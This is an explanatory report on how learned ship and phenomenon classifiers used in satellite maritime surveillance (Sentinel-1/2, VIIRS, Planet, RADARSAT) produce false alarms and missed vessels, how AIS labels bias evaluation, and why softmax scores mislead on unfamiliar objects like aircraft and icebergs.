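# Learned classifiers in satellite maritime surveillance: how they fail, how they can be assured, and what users decide on their output

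## From satellite image to ship alert

Satellite maritime surveillance is the search for ships, oil slicks and other things of interest at sea in images from orbit. It is part of Earth observation (EO), the imaging and measuring of the Earth's surface from satellites. The images cover far more water than people could search by eye, so software searches them first. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, models that developers train on large sets of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a ship looks like. Coast guards, fisheries inspectors, rescue services, navies and sanctions authorities act on the output, usually an alert with a position, a time and a score.

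In an invented example, a 40-metre longliner is fishing at night inside a closed reserve with its tracking signal off. Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, records a strip of sea that includes the boat and sends the data to a ground station. Skylight, a free monitoring platform run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), copies the image to its own servers, where a neural network marks a spot and gives it a score. Other software compares the spot with the positions that nearby ships are broadcasting and finds no match. A red dot then appears on the screen of a duty officer in a fisheries ministry (a matched ship would show in black), along with a small crop of the image so that she can judge the bright smudge for herself.

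In *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023), Beukema, Bastani and colleagues describe this route for the models they built at Ai2. They report a delay of about five hours for Sentinel-1, most of it spent getting the data down from the satellite. A boat travelling at ten knots covers fifty nautical miles in that time. The European Union's own service has much shorter nominal delivery times, 20 minutes for radar images and 40 minutes for optical ones, according to the European Environment Agency's product entry *Vessel Detection Service* (2018).

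### What the sensors record

Sentinel-1 carries a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends microwave pulses towards the sea and records the echoes. Processing combines echoes from successive points along the orbit into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Calm water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite and appears dark. A steel hull appears bright because its upright plates and corners reflect much of the pulse back. Radar needs no daylight, and microwaves pass through cloud and fog. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) therefore orders SAR images regularly for its pollution service and optical ones only on request, according to its *Maritime Digital Services Catalogue 2025* (2025). However, a SAR image has no colour, and a small ship in it is a few bright pixels.

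Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they need daytime and a clear sky. Sentinel-2, the European optical counterpart of Sentinel-1, records thirteen wavelength bands, some of them invisible to the eye, and ships reflect these bands in different proportions from other objects. VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, instead detects the lamps of fishing boats at night, but each of its pixels is 750 metres wide and a boat's lights fill only one or two of them.

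Skylight uses all of these. The figures that Beukema and colleagues give for one week in April 2025 show the trade between sharpness and frequency:

| Sensor | What it records | Pixel size | Time between passes | Delay | Detections that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS (3 satellites) | lights at night | 750 m | 12 hours | 1.5 hours | 95,764 |
| Sentinel-1 (1) | radar echoes | 10 m | 14 days | 5 hours | 54,713 |
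| Sentinel-2 (2) | reflected sunlight | 10 m | 5 days | 5 hours | 62,438 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (2) | reflected sunlight | 15–30 m | 8 days | 4 hours | 32,214 |

The fourteen days for Sentinel-1 have probably come down since, because Sentinel-1D lifted off on 4 November 2025, as EMSA's *Copernicus Maritime Surveillance* records.

Pixel size limits what a person or a network can find. At 10 metres per pixel, a tanker 300 metres long and 50 wide covers about 150 pixels, the longliner about three if it is 8 metres wide, and a 10-metre open boat about a third of one. To find such small boats, Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps human activity at sea, has turned to images from the company Planet. Even at their 3 metres per pixel, a boat of 5 to 10 metres covers only a handful of pixels (Vargas Poulsen, 2026, *Ask Global Fishing Watch*). That few pixels can just as well be sun glint or a whitecap.

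Beukema and colleagues report that their radar and optical models perform worse on smaller objects, with a marked drop around the size of a pixel. The models can still detect a boat smaller than a pixel, because its wake may be much longer than its hull. They also report that the models can resolve vessels from 3 metres to more than 400 metres long. Given the drop in performance at small sizes, detection of a 3-metre vessel is better read as possible than as something a user should expect.

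### What AIS adds

A detection does not identify a ship, so the services use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal by which many ships broadcast their identity and position. Receivers on shore pick up the signal near the coast, and receivers on satellites pick it up elsewhere. On 10 September 2025, EMSA took in 34.8 million AIS positions from satellites alone. Some services also use two other reporting systems, long-range identification and tracking (LRIT) and the vessel monitoring systems (VMS) of fisheries authorities. Telespazio UK's *Much more than a data request* describes a commercial product that correlates its satellite detections with all three.

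The AIS signal depends on the ship's cooperation. In *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II*, a review from NATO's maritime research centre and its partners, Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues (2020) report that messages come at irregular intervals, ships sail out of reception, some crews switch the transmitter off, and some messages are false. Gaps between messages run from several minutes to many hours. Vargas Poulsen counts more than two million small fishing vessels that rarely broadcast on AIS.

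When a detection matches an AIS position, the officer learns which ship it probably is. A detection with no match is called a dark vessel, whether it is a poacher, an open boat with no transmitter or a ship whose message no satellite received. Matching also introduces errors.

### Detector, classifier, score and threshold

A detector is a model that marks where objects such as ships appear in an image. To make the one for Sentinel-1, maritime experts marked 55,499 vessels by hand, and the developers at Ai2 trained a network to reproduce the marks. The first part of the network, a stack of thirteen layers of filters, turns the pixels into descriptions of the scene at four scales. The second part, a standard design called Faster R-CNN, proposes regions that may hold a vessel and scores each one. The developers also feed in earlier images of the same place, so the network can learn from the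 examples that a bright object that was in the same spot last month is more likely to be a platform or a rock than a ship.

A classifier takes an image, or an object that a detector has already marked, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Some services use a classifier to check a detector's output. Ai2 added one for Landsat images because the detector alone produced too many false alarms. This classifier, trained on about 2,000 detections that experts had judged, examines the patch around each candidate and confirms or rejects it. Other services use a classifier to add detail about the ship. Soldi and colleagues describe a small network that takes a ship's measurements from the image and assigns it to one of 14 types, such as cargo, tanker, fishing or tug.

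The score comes out of the last step. In many networks that step is the softmax function. The network computes a raw number $z_k$ for every class $k$ on its list and converts these numbers into scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, ship and background, and raw numbers of 2 and 0, the score for "ship" is 0.88. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Set it at 0.8 and the officer gets a dot on the map; set it at 0.9 and she gets nothing. The pixels are the same in both cases, and a person chose the threshold. (A score of 0.88 also need not mean that 88 of 100 such alerts are right, although it looks like a probability.)

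### Counting right and wrong alerts

The effect of a threshold shows up in counts. The following numbers are illustrative. A system examines 1,000 bright objects in a set of radar images, and someone has checked what each of them really was:

| | Ship | Not a ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| No alert | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The operational prior is the share of real targets in the stream that the system processes in service, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The prior depends on the sea rather than the model, but it affects precision, so the same model would have lower precision over emptier water.

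If a higher threshold removes 15 of the correct alerts and 25 of the false ones, precision rises to 94% (75 of 80) and recall falls to 75%. That may suit a patrol boat with little fuel, but probably not a rescue service looking for one drifting yacht. Where the two measures conflict, all of Ai2's models favour precision, because users told the team that they lacked the resources to chase vessels that were not there. The VIIRS model, for instance, drops every detection under cloud because moonlit cloud can resemble a boat's lamps, which means it also discards detections of real boats there.

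Developers often publish a single figure, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Beukema and colleagues report 82.7% for the Sentinel-1 model (up from 70.1% for an earlier version), 81% for Sentinel-2 and 76% for the Landsat detector. The developers made these measurements themselves, on images held back from training where such a set existed. The figures are useful for comparing versions, but an end user, the person or body that acts on the alert, learns little from them. In the illustration above, changing the threshold raises F1 only from 82% to 83% but cuts the share of false alerts from one in four to one in sixteen.

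### Patterns as well as ships

Some classifiers deal with the sea surface instead of objects on it. These phenomenon classifiers assign all or part of an image to a pattern such as an oil slick or internal waves, which travel along the boundary between water layers below the surface and show above as light and dark bands. Oil smooths the small ripples that send radar pulses back, so a slick appears as a dark patch. Many other things also smooth the water, and EMSA warns that detections from CleanSeaNet, its oil spill service, may come from algae blooms or upwelling water as well as from mineral oil. The alert sent to a coastal state therefore includes a confidence level as well as the position, area and length of the patch.

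Ship classifiers and phenomenon classifiers both work from a closed list of classes. Training needs labelled examples, and nobody can label a class that nobody has thought of. The softmax formula also makes the scores for the listed classes add up to one, whatever the input. A network with outputs for "ship" and "background" will therefore put an iceberg into one of the two. Adding an "other" class is of limited help. The 14 ship types in Soldi and colleagues include "other-unknown-reserved", but that class comes from the ship types in AIS data, so the network has learned the typical size of ships with that entry, not how to detect that an object is unfamiliar.

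### The services and their users

The largest public service in Europe is EMSA's Vessel Detection Service, which uses both SAR and optical images to report objects on the sea surface that "resemble vessels" (*What is Vessel Detection Service (VDS)?*). EMSA's *How accurate is VDS?* states that automatic algorithms make the detections and a human supervises them, but that "misdetections (or non-detections) can still occur", depending on the size, shape and material of the vessel, the quality and resolution of the image, and wind and waves. EMSA does not give a percentage for these errors. Its targets for Copernicus Maritime Surveillance, the programme through which most of these detections reach users, cover image delivery and the number of organisations served, not whether detections were ships. In 2025 EMSA delivered 95% of the images due, against a target of 90%, and served 78 organisations,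 against a target of 74.

It is also unclear how much of EMSA's detection uses neural networks. "Automatic algorithms" covers older statistical methods too, and EMSA says in its outlook for 2026 that it is still exploring artificial intelligence in image analysis for operational use. The service continues through 2026 with vessel detection layers, and can draw on eight very high-resolution optical satellites that EMSA added in 2025. Its users are national administrations and European bodies: Frontex for borders, the European Fisheries Control Agency, Europol, the anti-drug centre MAOC (N) and the EU's naval operations. Sanctions work may grow. *EU restructures EMSA*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that under a regulation published on 29 December 2025, EMSA has a round-the-clock centre whose output may support the implementation of sanctions.

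Skylight and Global Fishing Watch serve mainly fisheries and conservation authorities. According to a sponsored Grist article from late 2026, Skylight produces about 290,000 detections a week and serves more than 300 organisations in roughly 70 countries. Global Fishing Watch says in a release on the newswire Ritzau that it has accumulated 45 million vessel detections. Skylight's VIIRS detections were added to the Global Fishing Watch map in March 2026, and the two organisations announced a partnership in September. Skylight's *Ai2 and Global Fishing Watch unite to bring AI agents* describes their plans, mostly still at the planning stage, for a single detection pipeline, joint models and software agents that search the data at an analyst's request.

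Commercial integrators sell a similar combination to defence, intelligence and business customers:

- Windward and Vantor (2026) announced in April that Vantor's detections would feed Windward's platform, which joins them to AIS and other radio data. Vantor's system searches wide areas by radar, then points a sharper optical satellite at what it finds.
- Vantor, which grew out of the satellite company Maxar, also won a US Navy contract for identifying dark vessels in the Pacific, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific*, reported in September.
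- The data provider Kpler agreed with Airbus in October to add daily satellite images to its tracking of ships that vanish from AIS, according to Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*.

Different organizations often build the model, combine its output with other data, and act on the result. Ai2 builds the model and combines the data, and a ministry or coast guard sends the boat. EMSA combines the data, and the coastal state follows up. In the Windward arrangement, Vantor makes the detection, Windward links it to a ship's history, and a navy or trading company decides what to do. Those who act on the alerts vary a good deal in how much they can check. Ai2 has published its models and code and shows a crop of the image with every detection. A customer of a commercial service may have to ask two companies how often such alerts are wrong.

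## Objects mistaken for ships, and ships that are missed

In most false alarms, something real appears as a bright patch on dark water, and the detector gives it a high score because it resembles the ships in the training data. In *How it works*, a guide for users of the surveillance platform Starboard, Lehmann warns that almost every satellite image will yield some false detections, and lists debris, rocks, reefs, waves, aircraft, clouds, electrical interference and processing errors as causes. Most of these leave distinctive traces in the image, which developers use to filter out false detections, but nearly every filter also removes some real vessels.

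### Aircraft in optical images

An airliner over open water can look a lot like a ship in a satellite image. It is roughly 40 to 70 metres long, about the length of a trawler or a small cargo ship, so at Sentinel-2's 10 metres per pixel it appears as a short row of bright pixels. Its wings are only a few metres from front to back and may hardly show. Dark sea surrounds it, as it does most ships away from port, and a contrail can look like a wake.

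Networks rely on shape to identify ships. *Automatic Ship Detection of Remote Sensing Images from Google Earth* (2018) reported that its detector had learned the long, narrow proportions of ships and raised false alarms on roofs, container stacks, docks and floating objects with the same proportions.

Colour ought to give an aircraft away. Sentinel-2 records its wavelength bands one after another as it passes over, so each band catches a moving object in a slightly different place. Heiselberg (2019), in *Aircraft and Ship Velocity Determination in Sentinel-2 Multispectral Images*, puts the delay at up to 2.6 seconds, and at 2.085 seconds across the ten sharper bands. An object with apparent speed $v$ shifts by

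$$d = v\,\Delta t$$

An aircraft at 200 metres per second therefore moves about 400 metres, or 40 pixels, between the first and last of those ten bands, while a ship at 10 metres per second moves about two pixels. With all ten bands overlaid, the aircraft appears as a string of ten dots. An ordinary colour picture combines only blue, green and red, so the aircraft appears as three coloured copies spread over about half that distance. Ground processing realigns the bands, but Brockmann Consult points out that this works only for stationary or slow-moving objects.

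Height changes the displacement too. The satellite moves at 7.44 kilometres per second, so it views the aircraft from a slightly different angle in each band. An object at height $H$ appears to slide over the ground at

$$v_p = V_{\text{sat}}\,\frac{H}{H_{\text{sat}}}$$

where $H_{\text{sat}}$ is the satellite's own height of 786 kilometres. At 11 kilometres up, that comes to about 104 metres per second even for something that hangs motionless in the air. The effect adds to the aircraft's own motion or works against it, depending on its heading. One airliner near Amsterdam had an apparent speed of only 557 km/h. From the displacement and the direction of the contrail, Heiselberg calculated a true speed of 855 km/h and a height of 11,231 metres. The flight-tracking record gave 833 km/h and 11,582 metres.

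Even so, Skylight's *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, an older help page, lists aircraft with exactly this colour split among the model's known false positives. A likely reason is a shortage of examples. A network learns to reject what its training images show as background, and few of those images would happen to contain an aircraft over water. Each coloured copy is also a compact bright object of about the right size. (A model with only "ship" and "background" to choose from has no way to answer "aircraft".)

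A filter could measure the shift between bands and reject anything that moves too fast for a ship. Heiselberg estimates the error in the measured speed at 5 to 10 km/h, far less than the difference in speed between a ship at 36 km/h and a typical airliner. Alternatively, a service could run a second network beside the ship detector. Peder Heiselberg and colleagues trained one to find flying aircraft in Sentinel-2 images, using ADS-B, the aircraft counterpart of AIS, as the reference.

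The filters that Skylight and Global Fishing Watch describe include neither. One optional filter at Global Fishing Watch may even favour aircraft. In *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, Wei suggests keeping only detections with an inferred speed above 2 knots, because rocks and whitecaps leave no wake. The model infers speed from visual signs such as wakes, so an aircraft with a contrail might well pass the filter.

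No provider appears to have published how often aircraft cause false alerts. Skylight and Lehmann identify aircraft as a cause but give no rate. Planet's *False Positive Vessel Detection Results* does not list aircraft, although its entry for image artifacts might cover them. Users therefore cannot tell whether to expect one aircraft in a hundred alerts or one in a hundred thousand. The share is presumably highest under busy flight paths near the coast.

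### Glint, whitecaps and wakes

Sun glint and whitecaps, the patches of foam on breaking waves, can both trigger a detector because a small boat at 10 metres per pixel is also only a bright dot. Glint appears where the water reflects sunlight straight into the sensor. Swell and internal waves break the reflection into bright specks on darker water, sometimes with rainbow edges.

Infrared bands help distinguish whitecaps from ships because foam stands out less in infrared than in visible light. Skylight therefore advises users to open a doubtful detection in an infrared view, and a detector that receives an infrared band can learn the same difference. Glint depends on the angles of the sun and the satellite. Global Fishing Watch stores both angles for each small cell of every Sentinel-2 image, but the noise filters that Wei describes do not use them.

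Global Fishing Watch's detector for small boats faces the hardest version of this problem, because its targets cover only a few pixels even in Planet's 3-metre images. The first stage marks everything that might be a boat and estimates its length, speed and heading. It also marks glint, whitecaps and the wakes of passing boats, and Vargas Poulsen calls the result a "noisy pool" of apparent detections.

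Accepting so much noise is reasonable in a first stage, because a later stage can discard false candidates but cannot recover a boat the first stage missed. But the noise makes the raw output unsuitable for counting boats.

Global Fishing Watch filters raw Sentinel-2 detections with a second classifier. The classifier examines a one-square-kilometre thumbnail around each detection and gives it three scores, for fishing vessel, other vessel and noise, which sum to one. In a separate article on optical imagery, Wei lists rocks, coral reefs, wave crests, clouds and sea ice among the things the developers trained the classifier to reject. A detection reaches the public map only if its noise score is below 0.2 and it lies away from known structures and seasonal ice.

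Wei says these filters remove some real vessels and miss some noise. Users who want a set with very little noise can add the 2-knot speed filter, but it removes anchored boats and boats drifting with their lines out as well as whitecaps.

### Cloud

The detector sometimes mistakes a small detached cloud for a ship. Such a cloud is white, compact and about the size of a ship, but people can often recognise it because the water shows through it or because its shadow falls at the same distance and in the same direction as those of nearby clouds.

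Services deal with cloud mainly by excluding cloudy imagery. According to an older Skylight page, the service does not process Sentinel-2 images with more than 30% cloud, so the detector never searches the clear 60% of an image with 40% cloud. Global Fishing Watch offers a finer filter, which drops detections from cells with more than 5% cloud and keeps the rest of the image in use. For Landsat, Skylight adds masks for cloud and ice, according to its *Optical Imagery*. The second-stage classifier that checks Landsat detections is itself error-prone, with an F1 score of 72.2%.

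### Rocks, platforms and wind turbines

In a radar image, a steel tower is as bright as a hull, and a steep rock can be too. EMSA's *I can see bright white pixels in the SAR image* lists rocks, icebergs and wave crests as features that resemble vessels, and reports that wind turbines are sometimes labelled as undetected vessels.

Unlike ships, fixed objects stay in place, so Ai2's Sentinel-1 detector uses earlier images of the same location to tell the two apart. Adding earlier images did not improve the Sentinel-2 model. Beukema and colleagues suspect this is because turbines and platforms already look different enough from ships in optical images.

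Comparing an image with earlier ones doesn't help with new structures, because a turbine built last month is missing from the earlier images, just as a ship would be. After the Sentinel-1 model entered service, the team found that it was reporting newly built turbines in the North Sea as vessels. Ai2 now suppresses detections that coincide with recently mapped structures. EMSA's image providers also keep maps of permanent installations, and EMSA asks users to report mistakes so that the providers can update the maps.

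Using such a map to remove fixed structures can also remove vessels close to them, such as a supply ship alongside a platform or a boat fishing at the foot of a turbine. Global Fishing Watch's infrastructure data for December 2025 contained 57,823 oil and wind detections, so the areas where vessels may be missed are small but numerous.

Floating material has no fixed position to map. Skylight's help page mentions plankton and lines of litter, and the developers of the Sentinel-2 model learned only after deployment that in the Caribbean it mistook patches of sargassum, a floating seaweed, for vessels.

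### Icebergs and sea ice

A person can fairly easily tell a large iceberg from a ship in optical images because the iceberg is white, occasionally with pale blue edges, irregular in shape and without a wake. In radar images, small icebergs and small ships both appear as a few bright pixels, and rough water makes them harder to tell apart.

Yulmetova, Silva and colleagues presented the most detailed recent test, *Ocean Target Discrimination in SAR Imagery through Machine Learning*, in July 2026. They work at C-CORE, a Canadian research centre that has monitored icebergs by satellite for more than 30 years. The energy company Equinor supported the study.

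The images came from Canada's RADARSAT Constellation Mission and showed the sea off Newfoundland and Labrador. C-CORE's existing software first marked every spot that was much brighter than the water around it, using constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, the older statistical method, which adjusts its threshold to the local background. Analysts then decided what each spot was, using optical images, AIS and information from other companies. This produced about 55,900 targets in seven classes, including "noise" (clutter from waves and weather), "sea ice" (patches of ice that the software had marked as targets) and "artifacts" (false echoes that the radar itself produces).

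The team trained YOLOv8, a widely used network, on 80% of the targets and tested it on the rest. They did not smooth the images first, because smoothing can erase small targets. They also did not add flipped and rotated copies to the training data, as is common, because how a target looks on radar depends on the direction of view.

| True class | Targets in the dataset | Correctly classified | Main confusions |
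|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg in open water | 7,487 | 86% | vessel 4%, noise 4% |
| Iceberg in sea ice | 2,782 | 56% | sea ice 21%, open-water iceberg 20% |
| Vessel in open water | 3,026 | 86% | open-water iceberg 9% |
| Vessel in sea ice | 75 | 0% | iceberg in sea ice 38%, open-water vessel 31% |
| Noise | 7,552 | 82% | sea ice 12% |
| Sea ice | 33,940 | 95% | noise 3% |
| Artifacts | 1,049 | 100% | none |

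Merging the seven classes into icebergs, vessels and false alarms raises the overall accuracy from 90% to 94.5%. That figure is less impressive than it seems, because false alarms make up 76% of the targets. A program that labelled every target a false alarm would be 76% accurate and find no ships.

The merged model recognised 86% of vessels, labelled 10% as icebergs and dismissed 4% as false alarms. It also dismissed 11% of icebergs, which is worrying for navigation because full automation is meant to delete dismissed targets before anybody looks at them.

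Results were worst for ships in ice, but the evidence is limited. The dataset had 75 such examples, and the fifth used for testing held about 15, so one ship shifts the percentage by about seven points. Yulmetova and colleagues note that even human analysts find these cases hard without other data.

They also ran the whole chain on one image from 19 July 2023 that they had kept out of training. The image contained no sea ice, and the wind was 12 to 16 knots. The CFAR software marked 145 targets, and the network classified 91% of them correctly. It removed 70 of the 73 false alarms and found 10 of the 11 vessels. But it labelled 21 targets as vessels, of which only 10 were vessels, 8 were icebergs and 3 were false alarms.

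A patrol sent to every object labelled "vessel" in that image would have found a ship less than half the time, despite the 91% figure. This estimate is rough because there were so few alerts (the 95% interval is about 28% to 68%). Icebergs outnumbered ships 61 to 11, so even a modest error rate on icebergs produced almost as many false vessels as there were real ones. The test also does not cover ships that CFAR failed to mark, because the network never received them.

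According to *SAR object detections*, Global Fishing Watch's first radar release in 2022 left out large areas at high latitudes with significant sea ice and icebergs. This removed the false alarms in those areas, but also all the ships.

### Ghost images and interference in radar

A radar image can show a bright spot where the sea is empty. The satellite sends pulses in quick succession, and the processing must work out where each echo came from. It can assign some of the energy from a very strong reflector, such as a tanker or a harbour crane, to the wrong place, which creates a fainter copy some distance from the original. Engineers call this copy an ambiguity, or a ghost. Interference from other transmitters on the same frequencies can also add bright streaks.

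A detector may mistake a ghost for a ship because the ghost comes from a real ship's echo. The radar's pulse rate and viewing geometry determine how far the ghost appears from the ship, so a filter can check for a much stronger echo at that distance. Without this check, the ghost of a ship that is properly broadcasting on AIS can look like a dark vessel, because no ship is reporting from the ghost's position.

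A network can learn some of these patterns. The C-CORE model recognised every artifact in its test set, which Yulmetova and colleagues attribute to the artifacts' distinctive bright strips. Most of the artifacts were ambiguities that appeared as long streaks. The model may do less well on a compact ghost of a single ship, which has no such streak.

### Lights at night

Rocks, whitecaps and icebergs don't cause false detections in VIIRS images because they give off no light. But a boat's lights fill only a pixel or two, so its shape can't be used to identify it. Lightning, gas flares, moonlit cloud and the aurora can also produce a bright pixel, as can charged particles that strike the instrument over the South Atlantic, where the Earth's magnetic field gives satellites less protection.

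Skylight's pipeline for these images has three stages:

- A simple image filter picks out every source of light.
- Hand-written rules remove known sources that are not vessels. They work because lightning, aurora and the rest tend to form typical patterns, which vessels do not. Statistical tests also look for detections that line up suspiciously with the instrument's scan lines, and another rule suppresses noise at the edges of the image.
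- A small neural network judges what remains. Its inputs are the brightness, a map of land and water, the moonlight and the cloud cover. Ai2 trained it on detections that people had marked as right or wrong.

The developers also tried a single network for the whole task, but it needed far more computing power to reach similar results because the targets are so small and sparse. The small network runs on a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, so the team can retrain it with little computing power whenever new labels arrive.

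The pipeline's performance is harder to establish. No large labelled dataset existed for it, and Beukema and colleagues report no F1 score for VIIRS. They compared the pipeline with the industry-standard model on images that people had already checked, and wrote software tests for known failures such as aurora and moonlit cloud. These tests cover only failures that somebody has already noticed. The model was already in service when the team discovered that aurora caused false positives.

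The pipeline misses boats that show too little light, and Global Fishing Watch's *Frequently Asked Questions* cautions that many vessels fish with dim lights or none. Users of its map can now restrict Skylight's VIIRS detections to the brightest, which Global Fishing Watch describes as the most reliable. That setting suits a study of squid boats with powerful lamps but would be a poor choice for finding poachers who keep their decks dark.

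### Why detectors miss ships

A user can inspect a false alarm, but a missed ship produces no detection to inspect, so people usually learn of it from another source. Lehmann shows a high-resolution optical image in which the detector overlooked a 60-metre ship, which an analyst found only through its AIS position.

Small vessels are the most common difficulty. By one rule of thumb, a pixel should be no larger than a third of the vessel's length, so the shortest detectable vessel would be about 30 metres long in Sentinel-2 images and 9 metres in Planet's 3-metre images. Detectors can find smaller vessels by their wakes, so a boat is more likely to be detected when it is moving than when it is at anchor.

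Planet's *Technical Specification* reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.84 for the company's vessel detector, for vessels longer than 25 metres in open water. Planet measured both on a fifth of its labelled images, held back from training. Even in these favourable conditions, the model missed about one vessel in six. Planet gives no figure for shorter vessels or for water close to shore.

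Most fishing boats fall outside those conditions. In *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus*, Global Fishing Watch estimates that boats under 12 metres do almost all their fishing within 20 kilometres of the coast. Its example is a Planet image showing more than 40 boats during a two-day lobster season in the Florida Keys. It estimates that with Sentinel-2 alone it would have undercounted them by a factor of about ten. The organisation chose this single scene as an illustration, so the factor may not hold elsewhere. It reports that its newer detector, which uses Planet images, can find boats of about 5 metres, and smaller ones when they are moving.

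Length estimates are also unreliable for small vessels. Wei reports that the Sentinel-2 model probably overestimates the length of vessels under 30 metres, because they appear only as dots. This error affects any analysis that filters detections by length or groups hits and misses by length class.

Other misses depend on the sensor. Wood reflects radar weakly, so a wooden boat may not stand out from the waves. In an optical image, a hull close to the colour of the water can disappear, and cloud hides everything beneath it. The angle between satellite and vessel also affects detection. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* adds that optical imaging needs daylight. Sentinel-2 always passes at about 10:30 am local time, so a boat that fishes at night and is back in harbour by ten will never appear at sea in its images.

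Yulmetova and colleagues point out that operators of radar detectors commonly raise the detection threshold to reduce false alarms from waves and other clutter, and so miss many smaller targets.

Coastal masks have a similar effect. A mask marks which pixels are land, so that the software does not report houses and cliffs as ships. If the mask extends too far offshore, the software misses every boat in the covered strip in every image. Lehmann calls these misses chronic false negatives. Ai2 uses a coastline with 10-metre detail, which lets its models reject small rocky islands and still search close to shore.

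Global Fishing Watch switched to a new ocean-land mask for its radar data on 28 March 2026, after comparing it with the old one over two weeks. *Ocean-Land Mask Update in our Synthetic Aperture Radar Data Pipeline Solved* (2026) reports that the new mask added only 0.15 to 0.25% to the area searched. Yet 2.1 to 2.9% more vessel detections appeared, and 1.7 to 2.1% of the old ones disappeared, mostly near the shore. In Australia and South America, the losses were 2 to 5%.

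Some of the added detections may not be boats, since rocks and shoreline errors lie in the same strip. Still, the numbers are consistent with small craft crowded along the coast. A fisheries officer who compared February with April could mistake the effect of the new mask for a change in fishing.

### Labels taken from AIS

A detector may also miss ships because it was trained to ignore them. Labelling ships by hand is slow, so many developers use AIS broadcasts instead. They label an image patch "vessel" if a ship was broadcasting its position there, and "no vessel" otherwise. A patch showing a ship with its transmitter off, or without one, is therefore labelled "no vessel".

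Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, describe a model from the German Aerospace Center and the EU Satellite Centre. They took Sentinel-1 images of twelve busy American ports and paired each image with AIS reports sent within 20 minutes of it. To correct for drift, they moved each reported position to the nearest peak of radar brightness within 500 metres. They left out a one-kilometre strip along the coast. For every patch with a ship, they drew one without an AIS-confirmed ship from the same scenes, which gave 75,880 training examples in total.

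The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on separate test patches, meaning that a randomly chosen "vessel" patch scored higher than a randomly chosen "no vessel" patch 95% of the time. The test labels also came from AIS, so they contain the same mistake as the training labels.

An illustrative calculation shows how that distorts the results. Suppose 100 ships are present, of which 80 broadcast and 20 do not. The detector finds 72 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, and raises 10 alarms on empty water:

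| | Scored against AIS | Scored against the true situation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Precision | 72 of 90 (80%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

The AIS score omits the 12 silent ships that the detector missed and counts the 8 that it found as false alarms. Training on AIS labels also lowers the model's scores for silent ships, which are the ones a search for dark vessels is meant to find. Silent ships differ systematically from those that broadcast, since many are small fishing boats and some have reasons to hide. The mislabelling is probably slight in American ports, where large ships generally broadcast, but it would be much worse off a coast with thousands of small boats and few transmitters.

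Manual checking helps if it covers the right examples. For a second, smaller dataset, Vinge and colleagues inspected about 2,500 single-ship image crops and kept 2,010. They looked for ships in the wrong place, missing AIS information and lengths that did not fit the image. This cleaned up the examples of ships, but they did not check the examples of empty sea in the detection experiment in the same way.

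Ai2 avoids AIS labels for its Sentinel-1 detector. An early version came fourth in xView3, a competition whose organisers did not label all the data by hand. For the current version, maritime experts marked every vessel themselves, so a ship that was not broadcasting AIS can still be labelled if an expert can see it in the image.

An expert won't label a wooden boat that leaves no visible mark in the image, so recall measured against hand labels covers only the boats that people could see. AIS labels would include that boat only if it were broadcasting. A boat that is neither visible nor broadcasting is missing from both sets of labels, so neither test counts it as a miss.

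## Unknown classes and new sensors

Some services pass detected objects to a classifier that names the type of ship. Users care about the type because a fisheries inspector is looking for fishing vessels and a sanctions authority mostly for tankers. But the classifier can only assign types from a fixed list, and many objects at sea are not on it. Its training images also come from particular satellites, while services keep adding new satellites.

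*Distribution Shifts at Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper by Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, uses the term semantic shift for new classes and covariate shift for inputs that change while the classes stay the same. For a model trained only on ships, an iceberg is a semantic shift, while a tanker recorded by an unfamiliar radar is a covariate shift. Both are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they are unlike the model's training data.

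### A label for everything

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cargo, tanker and fishing, receives a crop of an optical image that shows an airliner 60 metres long. The numbers here are illustrative. The network computes raw numbers $z_k$ of 0.5 for cargo, −1 for tanker and 3 for fishing, because the object is narrow, bright and about as long as a large trawler. The softmax function then gives this score for fishing:

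$$p_{\text{fishing}} = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-1}+e^{3}} = \frac{20.09}{22.10} = 0.91$$

Cargo gets 0.07 and tanker 0.02, and the service records a fishing vessel with a score of 0.91.

The formula depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. If all three were ten lower, at −9.5, −11 and −7, the network would have found very little sign of any ship, yet the score for fishing would still be 0.91. The score only compares the classes on the list, so a poor match can still score high if the others are much worse.

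Raw numbers also tend to grow with the strength of the features behind them. If the airliner triggered the network's filters for long, narrow shapes twice as strongly, the three numbers might double to 1, −2 and 6, and the score for fishing would rise to 0.99. So an object can get a more confident label as it becomes less like anything in the training data. In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) point out that networks in related fields have made such confident errors, and that few researchers had looked for them in ship classification.

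The wrong label the object gets probably depends a good deal on its size. Vinge and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify ship types in Sentinel-1 images, with 62% accuracy on the most common types. They found that the predicted type was closely tied to the ship's length. Such a model would presumably label an iceberg as a type of ship of similar length.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) contrasts closed-set classifiers with open-set recognition, which must classify the known classes correctly and reject everything else. It lists the size of "everything else" among the main difficulties. An "other" class does little to help, and *Causal SAR ATR with Limited Data via Dual Invariance* (2023) notes that the "other types of ships" in one public dataset are so varied that they overlap with the named classes.

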